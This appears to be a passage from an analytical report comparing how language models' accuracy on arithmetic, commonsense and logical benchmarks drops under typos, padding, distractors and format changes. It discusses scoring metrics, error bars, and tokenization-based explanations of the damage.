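Without AQuA-RAT, the comparison is between GSM8K and the logical datasets. ReClor is the most useful of the logical datasets because its number of answer options is known and it fairly clearly tests logical reasoning.

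| Model | GSM8K: corrected drop (%) | ReClor: corrected drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.5 | 13.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| Phi-3-medium | 26.7 | 20.9 |
| Llama3-8B | 18.2 | 14.9 |

GSM8K has the higher value every time, but the size of the difference varies widely. For Llama3-70B the two values are practically equal, although its PDR was much higher on GSM8K (20.3% against 12.5%). GPT-4o and Llama3-70B also had losses on NumerSense and RiddleSense that were about as large as on GSM8K, or larger. GSM8K is thus one of the more fragile datasets in RUPBench, but not exceptionally so.

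### How precise are these figures?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. An accuracy *p* on *n* questions then has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is the typical error from drawing these questions and not others. With 300 questions and accuracies in the range seen here, the standard error is about two percentage points.

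RUPBench uses the same questions before and after perturbation. For such comparisons, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference on each question, which makes it smaller because hard questions tend to be hard both times. GPT-4o's 6.9-point loss on ReClor would have a standard error of 3.6 points if the two accuracies came from separate samples. With the same questions, the standard error depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong, which RUPBench doesn't report. It would be about 1.5 points if the perturbation only turned right answers into wrong ones, and about 2.3 if another 5% of answers changed in each direction.

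Dividing by 52.2 as before gives the corrected drop of 13% on ReClor a standard error of roughly 3 to 4.5 percentage points for a single perturbation. Averaging over nine perturbations should reduce this somewhat. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that, on a coding test with 164 questions, combining paired comparisons with averaging over repeated answers can cut the error to between one and two points.

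The improvement may be smaller for RUPBench, because its nine versions of each question are not independent. If GPT-4o misunderstands a ReClor passage, it may well fail on most versions. Miller found that ignoring this kind of dependence can make standard errors look a third of their actual size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for it by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases, and an analysis of RUPBench's data would need to do the same.

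On these numbers, GPT-4o's larger loss on GSM8K than on ReClor is probably real, because the difference is at least about two standard errors. Llama3-70B's difference is less than one percentage point and could easily be due to chance.

The choice of datasets adds further uncertainty. Drawing conclusions about commonsense tasks in general requires treating the nine commonsense datasets as a sample of possible ones. Romanou and colleagues do this for their own averages, computing confidence intervals by resampling whole benchmarks. GPT-4o's corrected drops range from 1.1% to 23.1% within the commonsense category. Its corrected gap between commonsense and logical tasks is 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.8 points based on the spread between datasets, so RUPBench could not reliably detect a gap of that size even if it existed.

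### Comparing tests of unequal difficulty

GPT-4o averaged 88% on the original commonsense questions and 79% on the logical ones. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that robustness usually rises with accuracy. Some of this is arithmetic, because a model that is right more often will also give matching answers more often by chance, so they calculated how often a model would give the same answer to all 24 versions of a question if its correct answers were spread at random. On film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, chance would produce consistency of only 33% to 54%, but the models' actual consistency was 81% to 94%. Consistency therefore rose with accuracy by more than chance would explain.

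Given that pattern, we would expect GPT-4o to be less robust on the harder logical questions. Its losses there are slightly smaller, which could mean that models are somewhat more robust on logical tasks but the tasks' difficulty hides it. Relative drops can't settle this because they don't account for how large a drop to expect at a given starting accuracy.

Image recognition researchers have a method for a similar problem. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) fits a line that predicts a model's accuracy on a changed set of images from its accuracy on the original set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) explains that a model's effective robustness is how far its accuracy on the changed set exceeds this prediction. The method compares models on one test, so it doesn't carry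 over directly to comparing tasks.

Both papers convert accuracies to a logit scale, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer to a wrong one, on which a change of a given number of percentage points counts for more near 100%. GPT-4o's odds on GSM8K fell from about 16 to 1 to 2.7 to 1, a factor of 5.9. On ReClor, with accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero, its odds fell by a factor of 1.5. Llama3-70B's odds fell by a factor of 2.8 on GSM8K and 1.6 on ReClor. On this scale, the drop on GSM8K is clearly larger for both models.

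Part of the commonsense gap also returns. With NumerSense removed and ART moved, GPT-4o's odds of answering correctly fell by an average factor of 1.8 on commonsense tasks and 1.4 on logical tasks. For Llama3-70B, the factors were 1.6 and 1.4. This is because both models started with higher accuracy on most commonsense datasets, so the same relative loss of accuracy meant a larger increase in errors.

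Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) raise other objections to PDR in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*. A fall from 80% to 10% gives a PDR of 87.5%, while a rise from 10% to 80% gives −700%, so a few improvements can distort an average. PDR may also be undefined for an item that the model originally got wrong. They propose Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, which treats gains and losses symmetrically. For GPT-4o's overall accuracies, Cohen's h is 0.60 on GSM8K and 0.16 on ReClor, so the gap is still wide.

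*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares perturbations by their effects on models' behaviour and internal activity, and finds that their ranking also depends on the metric and is only partly consistent across models.

The corrected drop measures the share of a model's usable performance that it lost, which is closest to the original claim. The odds are more informative for someone who cares about new errors in a system that is usually correct. The commonsense gap is so small that whether it appears depends on the scale, but the GSM8K gap has the same direction on both.

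### Other differences between the categories

Better scoring would not isolate the effect of reasoning type, because the datasets also differ in other ways. On GSM8K, models had to write a chain of thought and a numerical answer. On ReClor, they had to choose immediately between four options, which could sometimes help them recover from a misreading. The chain of thought may have made models more or less robust. Romanou and colleagues found that it made Claude Opus 4.5 more robust on most, but not all, of their benchmarks. If it did the same for the older models in RUPBench, their arithmetic losses would have been larger without it.

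The datasets also differ in length. Many commonsense questions are a single sentence, while ReClor and LogiQA2.0 include a passage to reason from. In Wang and Zhao's example of redundant phrases, a 12-word question from QASC gains 25 words of irrelevant truisms, which make up about two thirds of the result. Added to a 100-word passage, they would make up a fifth. Long passages may also repeat key information, which would make a damaged word easier to recover.

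Cosmos QA fits this idea, since it is a commonsense dataset with narrative passages and GPT-4o's corrected drop on it was only 5%. But PIQA has short questions and had the smallest drop of all. A fair test would hold length, answer format and prompting constant and change only the reasoning each question requires.

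## Do other comparisons find the same order of tasks?

Other comparisons only partly match RUPBench's order of tasks. Typos usually reduce accuracy more on arithmetic word problems than on other tasks. Other changes can reduce it more on commonsense or logical questions, and sometimes scoring the same answers with a different metric reverses the order. Few of the researchers set out to compare kinds of reasoning, so readers mostly have to work out the order from the tables of results.

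### How Brittlebench works

Brittlebench is software that takes an existing benchmark and produces altered versions of its questions. Romanou and colleagues developed it at Meta, and the latest version of their paper dates from October 2026. They used 15 changes in four groups:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted small words, spaces around punctuation, runs of spaces, merged words, split words |
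| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | A persona for the model, an emotional appeal, or an added explanation of the question |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new syntax or free rewording, all written by GPT-4o |

None of these is a structural perturbation.

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models: three Qwen 3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models, one with 8 billion and two with 70 billion. The six multiple-choice benchmarks were LogiQA, MathQA (mathematical word problems), ARC (grade-school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). None is a dedicated commonsense benchmark like CommonsenseQA, so the results are mainly evidence about arithmetic and logic.

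The next table shows how many accuracy points five of the models lost to the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

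Word-level changes hurt every model, but the effects of the other groups of changes varied by model. Padding barely affected GPT-5 but lowered the smallest Llama model's score by more than 20 points. Paraphrasing did little harm to any model except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rewrites may have made some questions easier by standardizing the language.

The results behind these averages vary widely between benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's word-level loss ran from 4.1 to 17.2 points.

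### Hard questions and unstable answers

A model can score 50% because half the questions are too hard for it, or because its answers change with the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate the two by splitting up the variance, a measure of how far results spread around their average. They write *Y* = 1 for a right answer and *Y* = 0 for a wrong one. With *D* for the question and *P* for the perturbation, the split is:

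Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

The first term, item difficulty, is how much a question's average result over all its wordings varies from question to question. The second term, prompt sensitivity, is how much the result varies across the wordings of one question, averaged over all questions. The brittleness score is prompt sensitivity divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers four questions under three wordings:

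| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Average | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four averages have a variance of 5/36, or about 0.139. The last column averages 1/9, or about 0.111. They add up to 0.25, which is the total variance of 12 results when half are right. The brittleness score is therefore 0.111 ÷ 0.25 = 44%.

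In this example, the model gets two questions right under each wording, so its PDR is zero even though its answers to B and C change. The brittleness score also has limitations. It doesn't count a switch from one wrong answer to another, and it depends on which perturbations the researchers chose. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so the score includes random variation between runs as sensitivity to wording. They therefore treat it as an upper bound.

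Wording accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models. The share was lower for the two commercial models, but still more than a quarter.

### Which benchmarks came out as brittle?

Romanou and colleagues score a benchmark by adding up each kind of variance over all the models, then dividing by the total. Perturbations accounted for more than half of the total variance on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty accounted for most of it on LogiQA, MathQA, ARC and TruthfulQA.

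This doesn't match the order in RUPBench. The logical and mathematical benchmarks fall into the same group, while MMLU, which Wang and Zhao counted among the resilient tasks, falls into the other. Both results can still be right, because a brittleness score measures a share of the variance, not the size of a performance loss.

An easy test can get a high brittleness score even when very few answers are unstable. If a model always answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other four right under two wordings out of three, its brittleness score is 68%, because there is hardly any other variance. On a harder test, the model might always get 40 questions right and 40 wrong. Of the remaining 20, it might get half right under two wordings out of three and the other half under one out of three. Five times as many answers are then unstable, but the score is only 18%.

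Claude Opus 4.5 seems to be close to the first case on MMLU. Typos lower its score there by only about 2%, compared with an average of 4.3 points across the six benchmarks. MMLU's high brittleness score therefore does not mean that this model loses much accuracy on it.

Romanou and colleagues attribute the high scores to saturation. Once models have mastered most of a benchmark's content, few stable errors remain, and the models differ mainly in their robustness to wording. The researchers don't regard this as a flaw in the benchmark itself.

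This explanation is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA. ARC's grade-school questions should be closer to saturation than GPQA's graduate-level ones, yet ARC is in the group where difficulty dominates. Guessing may explain GPQA's result better. If a model guesses anew for each wording, it will get the same question right under some wordings and wrong under others, and nearly all of the variance will count as prompt sensitivity. Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 43% over the six benchmarks, so it was probably guessing on many GPQA questions. A high brittleness score can therefore mean that a test is either too easy or too hard for the models.

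The score also doesn't directly support the claim about distinguishing models, because Romanou and colleagues calculate the variance within each model separately and then add up the variances, rather than directly measuring differences between models.

### Do perturbations change which model looks best?

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after every perturbation. A single perturbation changed the ranking in 63% of cases.

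That figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores. The three Qwen models averaged 82%, 79% and 76% on the original questions, so small changes in their scores can reorder them on a given benchmark. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, gives a better idea of the size of the change. With six models, one swap between neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. When prompts contained no solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for padding with new lines. Swapping first place with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth would give a correlation of roughly 0.82.

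*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports much steadier rankings on MMLU. Changes in vocabulary lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and changes in syntax by 1.64, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Rankings can hold steady if all the models lose similar amounts of accuracy, or if their abilities were far apart to begin with. A benchmark can therefore show a large loss of accuracy without a change in ranking, and rankings can also change when the loss is small.

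In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) treat a model's result on a benchmark question as a combination of its ability, the effect of the question's wording and random error. Average accuracy is a fair estimate of ability only if the wording effects cancel out. Benchmarks usually have only one wording for each question, so there is no way to check this. The same problem affects comparisons between tasks. If the original wordings of one benchmark happen to suit the models, perhaps because they appeared in the training data, almost any change to them will make the models look vulnerable on that task.

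### Two models on GSM8K

Romanou and colleagues also tried their changes on GSM8K with two of the models. These were the accuracies:

| Change | Qwen-32B (%) | Llama-3.3-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 53.8 |
| Word-level | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Padding | 20.5 | 49.2 |
| Augmentation | 53.7 | 65.6 |

Word-level noise lowered Qwen-32B's arithmetic score by 14.9 points and Llama-3.3-70B's by only 3.2. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the six word-level changes lowered their scores by an average of 2.5 and 3.8 points, respectively. Qwen-32B therefore lost about six times as much on arithmetic, which fits RUPBench's results, while Llama-3.3-70B lost slightly less on arithmetic. The most damaging word-level change on the multiple-choice benchmarks lowered each model's score by 7.5 points, which is still less than Qwen-32B lost on arithmetic and more than Llama-3.3-70B did.

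The accuracies on the original questions are suspiciously low, though. The older Llama3-70B scored about 86% on GSM8K in RUPBench, where the prompts included solved examples. Augmentation also raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy by 11.8 points, which is odd because a persona or an emotional appeal shouldn't improve a model's arithmetic. The models may have solved many problems but given their answers in the wrong format for the scoring program. Some of Qwen-32B's 44.6-point drop from padding could have the same cause, although Romanou and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable reasoning.

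Their results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, show that a score can fall sharply for causes unrelated to reasoning. Word-level noise cut Qwen-32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 48% to 2%. The models copied the noise into their code, which then failed to run.

### Do typos always hurt arithmetic most?

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, looked for the typos that would do the most damage. Their program works in three steps:

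1. It finds the words in a question that most influence the model's output.
2. It tries out typos in those words, such as a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
3. It keeps the typo that most raises the probability of the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question."

Gan and colleagues repeated this up to eight times per question and released the results as a benchmark called R2ATA. It draws on GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a mix of difficult tasks, some of them logical. The models wrote out a chain of thought on all three, which removes one difference between the tasks in RUPBench.

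The next table averages the results for one, two, four and eight typos. The last column corrects the MMLU figures for guessing, which GSM8K doesn't need.

| Model | GSM8K: PDR (%) | BBH: PDR (%) | MMLU: PDR (%) | MMLU: corrected drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 46.4 | 29.7 | 19.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 38.8 | 21.3 | 16.0 | 55.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.1 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 19.5 | 15.3 | 10.7 | 20.0 |
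| Vicuna-13B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 9.7 | 18.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 23.6 | 16.1 | 11.7 | 20.2 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 12.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 11.8 |

GSM8K has the largest PDR for six of the seven models, and MMLU has the smallest for all seven. After the correction, however, MMLU has the larger drop for four models and GSM8K for three. The first two models started too close to chance for their corrected figures to mean much, but the other five still show no consistent gap between GSM8K and MMLU.

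The order also depends on the typos being chosen deliberately, so R2ATA is better evidence about the worst typos than about ordinary typing. When Gan and colleagues placed four typos at random, Mistral-7B still lost more on GSM8K (4.5 points) than on the other two benchmarks (less than 2 points each). But Gemma-7B improved slightly on GSM8K, and Vicuna-33B lost less on GSM8K (0.8 points) than on MMLU (1.3).

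Typos affected GPT-4 much less. Eight typos, chosen for their effect on a smaller model, lowered its score by 7 points on GSM8K and by 4 on each of the other datasets. Gan and colleagues used only 100 questions per dataset for this test, so the difference between 7 and 4 points could easily be due to chance.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open-weight models on text with typos and found that performance fell most on mathematical problems and least on language inference. Language inference is the closest of their tasks to a logical one, because the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The typos came from a program, MulTypo, that tries to imitate ordinary typing. It uses the keyboard layouts of 12 languages, puts more errors in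 longer words and leaves numbers unchanged. People judged its typos more natural than random ones in most of the languages tested.

Whether this supports RUPBench depends on the kind of typo and on whether scores are corrected for guessing, which gets a third of the inference questions right. When the share of misspelled words rose from 10% to 70%, one Gemma model lost 15.0 points on mathematics and 12.6 on inference. After correcting for guessing, the losses are 28% and 56%, so inference looks twice as fragile. With cruder typos that ignore the keyboard layout, the corrected losses are 74% and 68%, so mathematics again looks slightly more fragile.

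Reading tasks can also look more robust than they are when they use yes/no questions, because guessing gets about half of those right. Zhu and colleagues found that swapped letters lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K by 13 points, while its accuracy on yes/no reading questions stayed stable.

### Scrambled letters and distractors give opposite orders

The clearest sign that the perturbation matters comes from a study with a different purpose. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, developed prompts that get a model to correct a question before answering it. To measure the benefit, they first needed to know how much GPT-3.5 Turbo lost without this help. GPT-4o produced the altered questions. The table shows the loss in percentage points:

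| Change | AQuA | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or changed letters | 16.2 | 6.6 | 20.6 |
| Look-alike symbols | 21.7 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 14.6 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Homophones | 17.7 | 9.3 | 14.8 |
| Distractors | 16.9 | 23.8 | 2.8 |
| Average | 17.4 | 10.6 | 10.1 |

On average, accuracy fell by almost the same amount on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, but individual changes to the input affected the two very differently. Scrambled letters lowered accuracy three times as much on CommonsenseQA as on GSM8K, while distractors lowered it more than eight times as much on GSM8K as on CommonsenseQA. Correcting for guessing widens the gap for scrambled letters, with drops of 36% on CommonsenseQA and 9% on GSM8K.

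A benchmark that averages over several perturbations can therefore rank either task as more vulnerable, depending on how many perturbations of each kind it includes. With a different mix, RUPBench could have ranked the tasks differently for the same models.

The distractors may have been harder to ignore in arithmetic because they contain numbers that a model could use in a calculation. In one example, the distractor in a problem about two people's ages is a clock that cost $45 and will need replacing in seven years.

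The two arithmetic datasets also differ in vulnerability, even for one model and one perturbation. Scrambling letters lowered accuracy on AQuA by more than twice as many points as on GSM8K. Newer models did better on AQuA, but not under every change. GPT-4o lost only 0.4 points to scrambled letters but 8.7 to distractors. It scored 79.5% on the original questions, which is further reason to doubt the 48.2% that Wang and Zhao reported for the same model.

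Mu and colleagues also tested working out dates and tracking objects as people swap them, which they class as logical tasks. Distractors slightly raised accuracy on the date task and on StrategyQA, a commonsense benchmark whose questions need several unstated steps. Mu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have prompted the model to draw on more related knowledge, but they don't test this.

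### When the form of the question changes

So far, the logical tasks have usually been among the steadier ones, but a study of question formats by Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, found the opposite. They used 300 problems from GSM8K and 300 from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories. A typical bAbI question asks where an object was before someone carried it to another room, and the answer follows from three facts in the story. Song and colleagues added two irrelevant facts to each story to make the task harder.

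They then asked for a short answer, a choice from a list, or a true-or-false judgement. The lists included "something else", which was sometimes the right choice. A program checked the final answers, and people checked whether every step of the written reasoning was correct.

The table shows the difference between each model's highest and lowest accuracy across six question formats: short answers, three kinds of five-option list and two kinds of true-or-false question.

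| Model | Final answer: GSM8K (points) | Final answer: bAbI (points) | Reasoning: GSM8K (points) | Reasoning: bAbI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.2 | 29.3 | 3.0 | 40.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 3.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 96.3 | 99.3 | 15.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama-8B | 67.3 | 67.0 | 5.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-1B | 42.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 | 20.3 |

Only GPT-4o's final-answer results varied much more on bAbI than on GSM8K. The weaker models' results varied widely on both, partly because these models favoured one answer regardless of the question. On true-or-false versions of GSM8K, Gemma-7B got 98% right when the correct answer was "true" and 10% when it was "false", so it must have answered "true" to nearly every question.

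The reasoning columns are more informative, because a lucky or habitual choice doesn't count as correct reasoning. In these columns, every model's scores changed more on bAbI than on the arithmetic problems, and the difference was very large for GPT-4o. The models could solve the arithmetic problems in almost any format, but they often failed to work through the stories when the question format changed.

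Rephrasing "Is the answer X?" as the statement "The answer is X" raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 51 points on true bAbI items and by one point on the matching GSM8K items. Song and colleagues noticed that models tended to pick "true" or "false" before solving the problem, which would make phrasing matter more than it should.

This result may not apply to logic in general, for two reasons. The bAbI questions were harder for these models. GPT-4o got 82% right in short-answer form, compared with 92% on GSM8K. Following objects through a story is also a narrow kind of deduction, quite unlike the arguments in LogiQA or ReClor.

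### What would a single benchmark suggest?

The table below compares the orders, with RUPBench in the first row. Of these studies, only RUPBench and the one by Mu and colleagues include all three kinds of task, so only the latter can test whether RUPBench's full order replicates.

| Study | Change | Score | Most affected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhao | Nine mixed changes | PDR | Arithmetic, commonsense, logical |
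| Romanou and colleagues | 15 surface changes | Brittleness score | MMLU and GPQA, then LogiQA, MathQA, ARC and TruthfulQA |
| Romanou and colleagues | Word-level noise | Points lost | Qwen-32B: GSM8K, then multiple choice; Llama-3.3-70B: almost equal |
| Gan and colleagues | Typos chosen to do damage | PDR | GSM8K, BBH, MMLU |
| Gan and colleagues | Typos chosen to do damage | Corrected drop | GSM8K and MMLU about equal |
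| Zhao and colleagues | Keyboard typos, all models | Loss of accuracy | Mathematics first, language inference last |
| Zhao and colleagues | Keyboard typos, one Gemma model | Corrected drop | Language inference, then mathematics |
| Mu and colleagues | Scrambled letters | Points lost | CommonsenseQA, AQuA, GSM8K |
| Mu and colleagues | Distractors | Points lost | GSM8K, AQuA, CommonsenseQA |
| Song and colleagues | Question format | Range of reasoning accuracy | bAbI, GSM8K |

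GSM8K ranks as the most vulnerable dataset more often than any other, but several of those results depend on a score that doesn't correct for guessing. Only one result shows a logical task as clearly more vulnerable than arithmetic on the models' written reasoning, and it comes from changing the question's format, which RUPBench didn't do.

A reader who relied on just one of these tests could easily misjudge a model. When distractors are added, GPT-3.5 Turbo loses less than 3 points on CommonsenseQA but almost a third of its accuracy on GSM8K. Misspelled input reverses the order, hurting accuracy more on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K.

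The risk is similar for stronger models. GPT-4o's reasoning score on GSM8K stayed within 3 points across all six question formats, but on bAbI the share of stories it reasoned through correctly ranged from 42% to 82% depending on the format. The GSM8K result would be the wrong one to rely on when choosing a model to answer questions about case notes or contracts, because it would suggest that format hardly matters.

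## Why do typos do so much damage to arithmetic word problems?

Typos can damage arithmetic word problems in at least two ways. They break words into unfamiliar tokens, and they sometimes change a number, which can change the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues, who studied the broken tokens in most detail, found that swapping two letters in a tenth of the words lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 20 to 28 points. It is unclear how much of that loss comes from misspelled words, because the typos could also change numbers.

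### Different typos hurt different tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four benchmarks: BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), PIQA, HellaSwag (choosing the best of four continuations) and GSM8K. None of these is a logical task. They used 1,000 questions from each, repeated the test with three random seeds, and added three kinds of noise:

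- **Wrong keys:** a neighbouring key replaces one character, so "reason" becomes "reaspn".
- **Swapped letters:** two adjacent characters change places, so "problem" becomes "porblem".
- **Fillers:** phrases like "um" or "you know" appear between the words, which stay intact.

Fillers affecting 10% of the words never lowered a model's score by more than 2 points. The table shows the drops from typos at the same rate.

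| Model | Typo | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Wrong keys | 6.6 | 17.0 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Swapped letters | 4.9 | 19.8 | 22.4 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong keys | 11.1 | 17.2 | 12.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swapped letters | 8.2 | 12.8 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Wrong keys | 11.6 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Swapped letters | 8.9 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 19.6 |
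| Qwen3.5-9B | Wrong keys | 7.5 | 16.7 | 17.0 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Swapped letters | 6.6 | 17.1 | 15.5 | 27.6 |

Swapped letters hurt performance on GSM8K's arithmetic problems most in three of the four models. With wrong-key typos, however, three of the models lost more on PIQA than on GSM8K.

Guessing again hides some of the damage. BoolQ and PIQA have a chance level of 50%, and HellaSwag has one of 25%. These are the chance-corrected drops, averaged over the four models:

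| Typo | BoolQ (%) | PIQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 26 | 58 | 40 | 21 |
| Swapped letters | 20 | 57 | 45 | 37 |

After the correction, GSM8K loses the least accuracy from wrong keys in every model, and PIQA loses more than GSM8K under both kinds of typo. Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable, partly because GSM8K accuracy fell most steeply as they added typos. With 30% of the words affected, GSM8K accuracy was 19% for wrong keys and 11% for swapped letters. But PIQA accuracy was then about 50%, the level of guessing, so it could fall no further.

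Two stronger models showed a similar split on 100 questions per benchmark. GPT-4o lost 18 points on GSM8K and none on PIQA with swapped letters, while it lost 4 points on GSM8K and 14 on PIQA with wrong keys. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode off, lost 15 points on GSM8K and 7 on PIQA with swapped letters, and 4 and 16 with wrong keys.

A test on Chinese arithmetic problems produced a 30-point drop, but this is hard to compare with the English results because the "wrong key" typos replaced a whole Chinese character with one close to it in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. That can turn a word into a different word, which is a bigger change than a mistyped letter.

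### From a typo to a wrong answer

Zhu and colleagues propose that a typo causes a wrong answer in three steps:

1. The misspelled word breaks into several rare pieces.
2. The pieces draw attention away from other parts of the question. As a model processes a token, numerical weights called attention determine how much each earlier token contributes. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on the broken pieces leaves less for everything else.
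3. The pieces also carry the wrong content, because the lists of numbers that represent them differ from the list for the original word. The model therefore attends too much to tokens that give it poor information.

In one GSM8K problem, typos from wrong keystrokes raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63. In the layers that Zhu and colleagues examined, Llama-3.1-8B put 67% of its attention on the fragments of the mistyped words. The model answered 4, a number copied from the problem, instead of the correct 14.

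However, the amount of diverted attention poorly predicts how much accuracy a model loses. When 10% of the words had swapped letters, broken pieces received about 31% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and only 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, yet both models lost about 28 points on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B also diverted more attention on BoolQ than on GSM8K, but lost far more accuracy on GSM8K.

Attention to the broken pieces is at least partly useful. When Zhu and colleagues reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attention to unusual tokens, its accuracy fell further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. The model was apparently using the pieces to work out the intended word.

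### Are longer prompts to blame?

Typos also make a prompt longer, because misspelled words take up more tokens. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems with typos, fillers or neutral padding. They matched the padding to the number of tokens that typos add.

| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4 |
| Fillers | 63 | 68.6 |
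| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2 |
| Wrong keys | 62 | 64.2 |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2 |

They conclude that broken tokens, not length, cause the loss. However, the model scored only 2 points lower with wrong keys than with padding, a difference of 10 problems out of 500 that could easily be due to chance. With swapped letters, it scored higher than with padding. The typos also did little damage here, whereas in the main results the same model at the same typo rate lost 18 points to wrong keys and 28 to swapped letters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about why typos usually do so much damage.

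Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swapped letters don't fit and rely more on a statistical analysis of 4,160 cases, drawn from all four benchmarks, in which the model had answered the original question correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation (how much typos had broken up the tokens) nearly doubled the odds of a flip, and nearly tripled them after adjustment for length. But the analysis pools typo rates from 5% to 30%, so the most fragmented questions generally contain the most typos, and more typos would go with more flips whatever the mechanism.

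The harmless fillers are better evidence that length isn't the cause, because they lengthened the prompts in all the main tests and made almost no difference.

### Splitting words without misspelling them

A more direct test of broken tokens is to split words into unfamiliar tokens without changing any letters. Zheng, Liu and colleagues did this on 20 benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?* (2025), splitting words either at random or into single characters. The table shows how many points two of the models they tested lost on the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues also used.

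| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B: random splits | Llama-3.1-8B: single characters | Qwen2.5-7B: random splits | Qwen2.5-7B: single characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 19.2 | 17.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| PIQA | 12.6 | 18.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| HellaSwag | 14.2 | 23.4 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| GSM8K | 11.7 | 16.0 | 6.1 | 8.5 |

Unfamiliar splits clearly do some damage, but they don't single out arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B lost less on GSM8K than on any of the other three.

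Splitting the whole text into single characters lowered this model's accuracy on GSM8K by 16 points. In the main results of Zhu and colleagues, swapping letters in just a tenth of the words lowered it by 28 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and the model started from a higher accuracy in the first. Still, it suggests that broken tokens cause only part of the drop, and that much of it comes from the wrong characters themselves.

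Zhu and colleagues reached a related conclusion by imitating the errors of scanning software. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, these errors broke up the tokens more than swapped letters did but hurt GSM8K accuracy less. Accuracy fell from 95% on clean text to 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swapped letters. They suggest that the model is more familiar with the pieces that scanning errors produce. So even on their account, the number of broken tokens doesn't determine how far accuracy falls.

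### Restoring attention and content

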